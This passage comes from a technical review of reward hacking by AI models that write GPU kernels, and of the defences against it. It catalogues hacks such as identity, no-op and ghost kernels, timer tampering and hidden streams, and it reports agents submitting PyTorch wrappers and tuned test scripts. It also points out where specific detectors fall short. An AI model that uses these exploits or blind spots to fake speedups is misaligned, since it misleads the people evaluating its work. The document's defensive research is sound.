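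Their own check records every Triton kernel the program launches as it runs, and marks the program incorrect if there are none. It does this in both of PyTorch's modes, training and evaluation, because one hacked program had skipped the real computation in training mode to look faster.

Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without this check, then scored both versions on Level 2 with the check switched on. The version trained without it stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the other kept improving well beyond that point. Both were scored the same way, so stricter scoring cannot explain the difference. Rewards for hacks probably crowded out the learning of real kernels.

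One pair of training runs is still weak evidence, because a plateau can have other causes. The version of Kevin without feedback between rounds also levelled off after 50 steps, and it had rules against hacking throughout. Repeating both of Liu and colleagues' runs with different random seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

They also tracked a larger, 14-billion-parameter model during training with the check on, and its hacking rate on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. This drop offers only limited reassurance. The rate seems to come from the same check that withheld the reward, so a model could lower it by writing either useful kernels or trivial ones that run.

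Liu and colleagues did see the model write trivial kernels, which they call "lazy optimization". In one program, the model's kernel replaced a small sum and took 0.014% of the GPU time, while PyTorch did the rest. To discourage this, they added the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels to the reward. They also used this share to filter the training data, dropping every program below 30% and keeping every program above 40%. These changes substantially raised the number of kernels that beat PyTorch by at least 20%.

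The filter can throw away good kernels. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds for a task and spends 8 of them on a convolution that its library already runs well. A kernel that does the remaining work in 1 millisecond gives a real speedup of 1.11x, but it accounts for only 11% of the GPU time, so the filter drops it. A bad kernel that takes 6 milliseconds for the same work accounts for 43%, so it stays in the data even though it slows the whole program to 0.71x of PyTorch's speed. The bad kernel's low score should still discourage the model from copying it, but the model learns nothing from the better kernel.

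Liu and colleagues then compared their kernels with code compiled by torch.compile. On Level 2, 25.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled code. For GPT-5, the shares were 28.6% and 3.6%. Most of the kernels just do what a compiler already does automatically. No hacking check would have revealed this, because the kernels are correct and their timings are real.

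### Six hacks and two detectors

Makora, a company with its own kernel-writing agent, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six hacks observed in that work. In all six, PyTorch does the real computation and any custom kernel is there for show. The last two columns of this table show how Makora's first detector and Liu and colleagues' launch recording would handle each hack.

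| Hack | What the code does | Caught by following names | Caught by recording launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation directly | Yes | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Yes | Yes |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No | Yes |
| Identity kernel | Copies PyTorch's finished result | No | No |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | No | No |
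| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | No | No |

Makora's first detector starts at the program's entry point and collects every function mentioned there, then every function mentioned in those, until it finds nothing new. If the collection contains no GPU kernel, the program scores 0. This guarantees only that the code mentions a kernel, although Tehrani and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that one launches. Even the two hacks it catches would get through if the program also contained a kernel that the code does mention.

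The other detector is GPT-5, which checks each program that passes for known hacks and new ones. It can recognise that adding zeros achieves nothing. However, it is also the model that Makora was training, so it may overlook the same things when judging programs as when writing them.

Ordinary tests are no help with these hacks. The output comes from PyTorch, so it passes at any tolerance and on any input, and the speedup is close to 1, well within the hardware's limits. The damage is in the reward. Tehrani and colleagues give a correct kernel

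R = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

with the speedup measured against compiled PyTorch. A program that matches the compiled code gets 0.55 and one that is twice as fast gets 0.77, so a copied reference can earn about 70% of the reward for a genuine 2x speedup.

After training, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved correctly in one attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share on which it beat the compiled code rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. As with Kevin, these gains don't measure how well the detectors worked. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often the model hacked or what happened without the checks.

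### Longer searches and false gains

An agent can exploit a weak test without training, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores highest. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the score the agent could see improved but the results on held-out tasks did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%.

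A kernel tuned honestly for one matrix size, with no gain at other sizes, would also count as a hack, so the 73.8% is not a rate of cheating.

The trend over time is more informative because the definition stays the same. The share of hacked results rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. If each step had the same independent chance of producing a hack, the ten-step figure would imply about 3% per step and 95% after 100 steps. The slower rise suggests that some tasks are easy to exploit early and others stay hard to exploit for a long time. The increase also means that a harness tested on ten-step searches can look much safer than it will be in longer ones.

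The study also tested whether agents hacked less when asked to criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. This lowered hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings hacking increased. Self-criticism may be worth adding to an agent, but it cannot replace a check that the agent does not control.

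### What code inspection misses and wrongly flags

KernelBench's developers added a static checker in January 2026, based partly on Kevin's rules. Without running the code, it searches for PyTorch calls used in place of a kernel, error handlers that fall back on PyTorch, and missing features of the required GPU language. The developers warn that the list is incomplete and doesn't replace checks on the running program.

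A text search misses any fault in code that looks normal, such as the wrong index in Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel or the unused convolution in Sakana's softmax kernel.

Language models can follow what code computes to some extent, so Sakana used them in its September 2025 work to predict which kernels would fail and avoid wasting GPU time on them. These verifiers were 73% to 82% accurate after being tuned on 30 kernels for each type of error.

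That is high enough to help choose what to run first but too low to disqualify anyone. Suppose 35 of 1,000 submissions are hacks, and a judge is right 80% of the time about both hacks and honest kernels. It catches 28 of the hacks but also flags 193 of the 965 honest kernels, so only about one flag in eight is correct. In the Meta and Stanford audit of 453 fast kernels, two judges raised objections to 48 and agreed on only six.

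*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a personal blog post, describes entering a METR challenge to write a fast prefix sum, which computes running totals, while Claude monitored for reward hacking. The author reports that Claude flagged legitimate work. We can't tell from one person's account how often this happens, but an unusual optimisation can look like an exploit to a reader who expects ordinary code.

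Developers combine these methods in different ways. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) tabulates the measures that kernel-writing systems report. ForgeKernel uses tolerance tests and rejects programs that hand the work back to the reference. CUDA Agent, which also trains its model, relies on automated verification and profiling. A system built by Cursor and NVIDIA relies on SOL-ExecBench's rule against times below the hardware floor. The table lists no measure for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system.

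### Using one model to attack the harness

Most of these rules came from exploits that someone had already found. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for exploits in advance. One language model tries to pass a test without solving the task, and another patches the test to block whatever worked. The patch stays only if a legitimate solution still passes. This repeats until the first model fails or the budget runs out.

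They ran this on KernelBench's Level 1 for about a day, with Google's small Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer. They then tested the patched harness on one matrix multiplication task, since all Level 1 tasks share the same checking code:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
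| Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count of real submissions, because the attackers stayed the same and only the harness changed. It also shows that a weaker model can find defences that hold against stronger models. The weaker model could read the harness code during the search, but the stronger models in the final test could not, so an attacker who can read the patched code may do better than they did.

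KernelBench was probably easier to defend because its tasks share a harness, so a patch found on one task could protect all the others. On Terminal Bench, whose command-line tasks have separate tests, the same method lowered the success rate of published exploits only from 50% to 39%.

The loop also produced a serious false rejection. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference as the only legitimate solution when testing each patch. One patch blocked `load_inline`, PyTorch's tool for compiling CUDA code inside a Python program, but the reference still passed because it doesn't use the tool. Kevin is prompted to use `load_inline`, so a harness with that patch would reject every kernel it writes as instructed. Zhong and colleagues report that the patched harness still accepted honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro at the previous rate, which may mean those solutions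 used something else, such as Triton. Testing each patch on known good kernels in several GPU languages would have exposed the problem.

### KernelGuard

Competitions test a check harder than benchmarks do, because entrants can win money and can adapt after each rejection. *KernelBot* is an open platform for contests in writing GPU code. Its evaluation code is public, and its organisers publish all submissions when a contest ends. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report that entrants got past the evaluation code with exploits that ranged from tampering with the timer to producing physically impossible scores.

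They built KernelGuard to catch such submissions. It has three parts:

1. Static rules, which experts wrote at the start, search the code for known hacks.
2. A hardware-floor check looks for times that are physically impossible. Baslak and colleagues set it conservatively, which lowers the risk of rejecting a fast but honest kernel and lets more modest false speedups through.
3. A language-model judge, which can use tools, examines submissions for hacks. When it is highly confident of a finding, that finding becomes a new static rule.

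The last step addresses the cost and inconsistency of language-model judges. The contests in the study received about 5,700 submissions a day. A rule can check all of them cheaply, gives the same verdict each time, and lets an entrant or organiser see why a submission failed. The risk is that a rule based on a judge's mistake about one legitimate kernel will keep rejecting everyone who uses the same technique, when the mistake alone would have affected only one entrant.

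Organisers can check for this by running new rules on submissions that people have already reviewed. The public *KernelGuard* documentation describes an audit mode that uses manual reviews and can compare old results with new ones. It also describes a default profile and a strict one, which is meant to find more hacks for review, so organisers should expect more false alarms.

Entrants can study public rules to find ways around them. For CANN Bench, the benchmark for Huawei's processors, Gao and colleagues publish the principles, for example that the submitted kernel must do the measured work, but keep the details that trigger a rejection private. This makes the detector harder to evade, but honest entrants also have a harder time challenging a rejection. A hardware floor can be entirely public, because knowing the limit doesn't help a kernel run faster than the chip allows.

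### How much of the fall is real

Baslak and colleagues measured KernelGuard on three AMD contests over 32 days. The contests may have been part of the hackathon described in AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026), which had a $1.1 million prize pool. Before the organisers added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were, compared with about 1,400 expected at the old rate.

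The fall would be too large to attribute to chance if the submissions were independent. They were not, because an AI agent can send in hundreds of versions of the same idea. If 50 agents had each submitted about 100 hacked versions, they would account for all 4,889, and the rate would have dropped once they left or moved on.

There was also no control group. Entrants may behave differently near the end of a contest, when they are polishing kernels that already work, than at the start. If the organisers had added KernelGuard to the three contests on different dates, the contests still without it could have served as a comparison. A fall in each contest just after KernelGuard was added to it would have been hard to explain in any other way.

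KernelGuard could also have lowered the count by reducing how many times each cheating agent submits. An agent that finds a working exploit keeps refining it, and every refinement adds to the total. If the first version fails, the agent may stop after one or two submissions. That helps the leaderboard, but the number of entrants who try to cheat may have fallen by much less than 89%.

The hardest problem is undetected hacks. If experts based KernelGuard's rules on exploits from the earlier period, it will detect those better than new ones, and the rate will appear to fall even if entrants cheat as often as before. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If KernelGuard detects 90% of the hacks from the earlier period, the true rate in that period was 3.83%, and detection would have had to fall below 10% for the true rate to have stayed the same. If detection fell by half, to 45%, the true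 rate afterwards would be 0.82%, still a drop of almost four fifths.

False alarms matter more as hacks become rarer. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions would have flagged about 400 in the later period, more than twice the 152 submissions that Baslak and colleagues count as hacks. If the 152 include everything KernelGuard flagged, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.37%. If they include only confirmed hacks, the rate could have been higher.

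Reading a random sample of unflagged submissions would help estimate how many hacks went undetected. If reviewers read 800 and found no hacks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.37% of the unflagged submissions were hacks. There could still be up to about 150 undetected hacks, as many as KernelGuard found. Since only the leading entries win prizes, the organisers would learn more about the fairness of the results by having experts read and re-time every kernel near the top of each leaderboard.

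## Formal proof and equivalence checking

A proof of equivalence shows that a candidate kernel gives the same output as its reference for every input, whereas a correctness test checks only a few. Requiring such a proof stops a model from passing by tailoring its kernel to how the harness draws random numbers. Testing every input isn't feasible, because even a list of four 32-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

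Proofs about kernels come in two kinds. A safety proof shows that the kernel never reads or writes outside its memory and that it has no data races, in which one thread writes to a location while another is using it. An equivalence proof shows that the kernel computes what the reference computes. A kernel that does nothing is safe, so a safety proof alone would have passed the kernels that never wrote their output and were graded on the reference's answer, which was still in that memory.

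### Kernels written together with their proofs

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) asked AI agents to prove both safety and correctness. They had found that KernelBench still accepted three faulty softmax kernels: one that lacked a necessary barrier, one that skipped half the outputs, and one that stored every value one position too far to the right.

Their agents wrote in Kuiper, a language in which a program includes a specification of its result and a proof that a checker can confirm. For matrix multiplication, the specification is that each output entry equals the dot product of a row of one matrix and a column of the other. The agent also supplies facts that the checker can't derive on its own, for example that after l steps of the loop the running sum equals the sum of the first l products. Once the checker accepts the program, a compiler turns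 it into CUDA.

The agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, first wrote a kernel that passed KernelBench's tests and then added the specification and proof. With human guidance and review, they produced kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. The paper's text lists 14 kernels with exact specifications and 86 with approximate ones, but its appendix lists 22 and 78.

An approximate specification ignores rounding. It guarantees that the algebra is right but sets no limit on the numerical error. In one task, which multiplies a matrix by a vector, each output is a sum of about a million products. A kernel that added them from left to right failed KernelBench's test with an error of 53.5. Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits lost in each addition, cut the error to about 0.03. The same specification fits both versions, so only the test could tell them apart. (Martínez and Sorensen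 describe the outputs as "of order one". If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, they are closer to 262,000, and 53.5 is an error of 0.02%.)

Early on, the agents also repeatedly tried to avoid the work by submitting Python wrappers that called the PyTorch reference, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and their own test scripts with tolerances tuned to pass. The proof checker could not catch these because the code that produced the answer never went through it. The researchers banned such solutions in writing and reviewed every task by hand. They also search the code for `admit`, a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof. A few claims about which parts of the GPU can use which resources still rely on `admit`.

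Success on all 100 tasks is therefore strong evidence that agents can write verified kernels, but it doesn't show whether the kernels are fast. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that their kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA.

### Adding proofs to existing CUDA code

Most kernel-writing models produce CUDA or Triton, so a method that works only for a new language has limited use. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) starts from finished CUDA kernels. An AI agent annotates the code, and the VerCors verifier checks the annotations.

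VerCors proves safety by tracking permissions. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write and any fraction to read. If the annotations divide the permissions so that every thread has what it needs, no thread can write to a location while another is reading or writing it.

The agent proved 74 of 100 AI-written Level 1 kernels safe, taking an average of about three minutes each. Chatterjee and colleagues blame 17 of the failures on the solver inside VerCors, which can fail on a correct program after an insignificant change. They verified one of these kernels by manually limiting the facts the solver had to consider. In the remaining nine cases, the agent did not find suitable annotations or VerCors did not support the code. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of a bug, and a harness that required a proof would reject many good kernels.

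A successful proof can also depend on conditions that someone has to check. Chatterjee and colleagues print a sigmoid kernel in which, they say, several blocks of threads write to the same leftover elements when the input length isn't a multiple of four. In the printed code, this happens only if a block has one or two threads, and real blocks usually have hundreds. Their agent often adds a condition such as "exactly 256 threads per block", which rules out the race in this kernel, but the proof holds only for launches that meet the condition. Any kernel passes if a condition can never be true, so they also ran basic checks for impossible conditions.

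Equivalence was much harder to prove. The system translates the PyTorch reference into Rocq, a language for mathematical proofs. An agent writes a second formula to match the CUDA code and proves it equal to the translated reference. A language model then turns the result into an annotation, and VerCors checks the CUDA code against it. This worked for 14 kernels, all simple operations in which each thread computes one output. For three loss functions, the agent verified the first of two kernels but not the second, which adds up the results.

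The language model's translation is the weak step, as one of the paper's examples shows. The agent proves that ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, which gives 2 for an input of 2 and 0 for −2. The printed annotation and kernel both use x + |x|/2, which gives 3 and −1. This may be a misprint, but VerCors could accept the pair because the kernel matches its annotation. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the translations by hand for this reason. But a specification is short and reusable, so a person can review it once and apply it to many kernels.

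### A tiled sum, worked through

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes Volta, a tool that needs neither annotations nor a language model. Volta reads the low-level code of two NVIDIA kernels and compares the formulas they compute. For example, the reference might add four numbers in order, while the candidate splits the work between two threads.

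1. Volta runs both kernels on the symbols a, b, c and d instead of numbers.
2. The reference produces ((a + b) + c) + d.
3. In the candidate, thread 0 stores a + c and thread 1 stores b + d. Both wait at a barrier, and thread 0 then adds the two results to get (a + c) + (b + d).
4. Volta records which thread reads or writes each location. If the barrier is missing, thread 0 could read the second result before thread 1 has stored it, and Volta reports a race.
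5. Volta rewrites both formulas in a standard form, a + b + c + d, and finds that they match.

The two threads could run in many orders, but Volta tries only one. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock in that order, every other order gives the same result. They checked the argument's central step with a proof assistant.

The proof shows that the two sums are equal for all real numbers a, b, c and d. It covers only lists of four numbers and assumes that the GPU calculates without rounding. With the values 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the reference returns 1 and the candidate returns 2. The candidate is correct here, but the proof would also hold if the candidate were less accurate than the reference.

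Because of the same assumption, Volta cannot detect reduced precision. It treats a conversion from 32 bits to 16 as no change, so it would accept a kernel that gains speed this way. It would also accept one that uses the one-pass variance formula.

Volta can nevertheless handle some demanding kernels. It proved several versions of FlashAttention equivalent to a plain implementation, and did the same for three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code and an AI-written convolution 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. Comparing the formulas took less than three minutes in every case. Volta also found races in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on sums. Those three rely on neighbouring threads staying in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees, but they would pass a test on hardware where the threads do stay in step.

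Volta can't check every kernel. The sizes must be fixed, and the code may not branch on the data. This rules out sorting and GPT-5.5's cumulative product kernel, because that kernel stops when the product reaches zero. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which most normalizations need, or the asynchronous copying that many of the newest kernels use.

Volta compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way, which is a more serious gap for AI-written code. In the paper's matrix multiplications, each block computes one 64 × 64 tile of a 4,096 × 4,096 output. A kernel that computed the first tile and left the other 4,095 unwritten would pass. Checking every block would close the gap. At about 130 seconds per block, that would take six days on one processor core, or a little over an hour on the 128-core machine that Driscoll and colleagues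 used, if that machine had enough memory.

### Random tests in a finite field

Mirage (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a program that searches for faster versions of neural-network operations, checks equivalence with random tests over a finite field instead of floating-point numbers. One example of a finite field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by p. For p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except 0 are all exact. Because nothing is rounded, the test can require the two outputs to match exactly, with no tolerance.

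The method works because sums, matrix multiplications and convolutions are polynomials in their inputs, and two different polynomials rarely agree in a finite field. They agree only where their difference is zero, and a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 1 differ by 2x, which is zero only at x = 0. For p = 101, a random test misses the difference once in 101 tries. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables:

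chance of missing a difference ≤ d / p

With a prime near two billion and polynomials of degree 3, the chance that one test misses a difference is at most about 1.5 in a billion. If the tiled sum above left out d, its result would be wrong unless d happened to be 0.

Ordinary random tests give no such guarantee, because a wrong formula can stay close to the right one on every likely input. Finite fields have no notion of closeness, so a test over one compares results exactly. The wrong algebra for transposed convolutions that passed within the tolerance in *KernelBench-Verified* would almost certainly fail a finite-field test.

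The method covers only a narrow range of operations. Wu and colleagues allow matrix multiplications, convolutions and similar operations, as well as division and a limited use of exponentials. ReLU, max pooling and clamping are excluded because they compare numbers, and a finite field has no consistent order. For p = 7, adding 1 to 6 gives 0, so calling some numbers positive makes no sense. Mirage therefore splits a program into parts that fit the method and optimises each one separately.

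Researchers also disagree about exponentials. Wu and colleagues claim that more testing can make the chance of error as small as desired. Driscoll and colleagues object that the procedure "lacks provable soundness", because the theorem behind it covers only coefficients that are algebraic numbers, which excludes π and e. If that is the whole objection, it should matter little in practice, since the constants stored in a program are fractions and all fractions are algebraic.

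The test also checks Mirage's own description of a computation rather than CUDA code. To check a language model's kernel this way, someone would first have to translate it into that description, and a translation error could hide a bug in the kernel.

### The 2025 exploits under proof

An equivalence proof would fail for a kernel that never writes its output, because the memory's old contents could be anything and won't always equal the right answer. It would also fail for a kernel that writes only part of its output, as long as the proof has to cover every block.

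GPT-5.5's ReLU, which returned its input unchanged, would fail too, because an input of −1 should give 0. But the shortcut was in the code that decides whether to launch the GPU kernel, and the kernel was a correct ReLU, so a tool like Volta, which reads only the GPU code, would find nothing wrong. The proof has to cover the whole function that the harness calls. Even the Kuiper solutions include small pieces of unverified code connecting PyTorch to the proved code, which is why people had to review them.

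A kernel that returns only zeros would be proved correct for the Level 2 tasks whose output is zero for all inputs and weights. In problem 23, the zeros depend on PyTorch's starting weights, so the same kernel would fail a proof that treated the weights as inputs. A kernel that scales rows instead of multiplying by a diagonal matrix would also be proved correct in real arithmetic. Martínez and Sorensen list that task as "Diag matmul / RowScale", which suggests that their solution uses this shortcut.

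These proofs would not detect a hidden stream or a replaced timing function, because neither has to change the output. A program that uses PyTorch for all the computation is equivalent to the reference by definition. A harness that required proofs would still need to check the timing, and it would have to time exactly the code that the proof covers. Otherwise a candidate could provide a slow, correct kernel for the proof and run a different one during timing.
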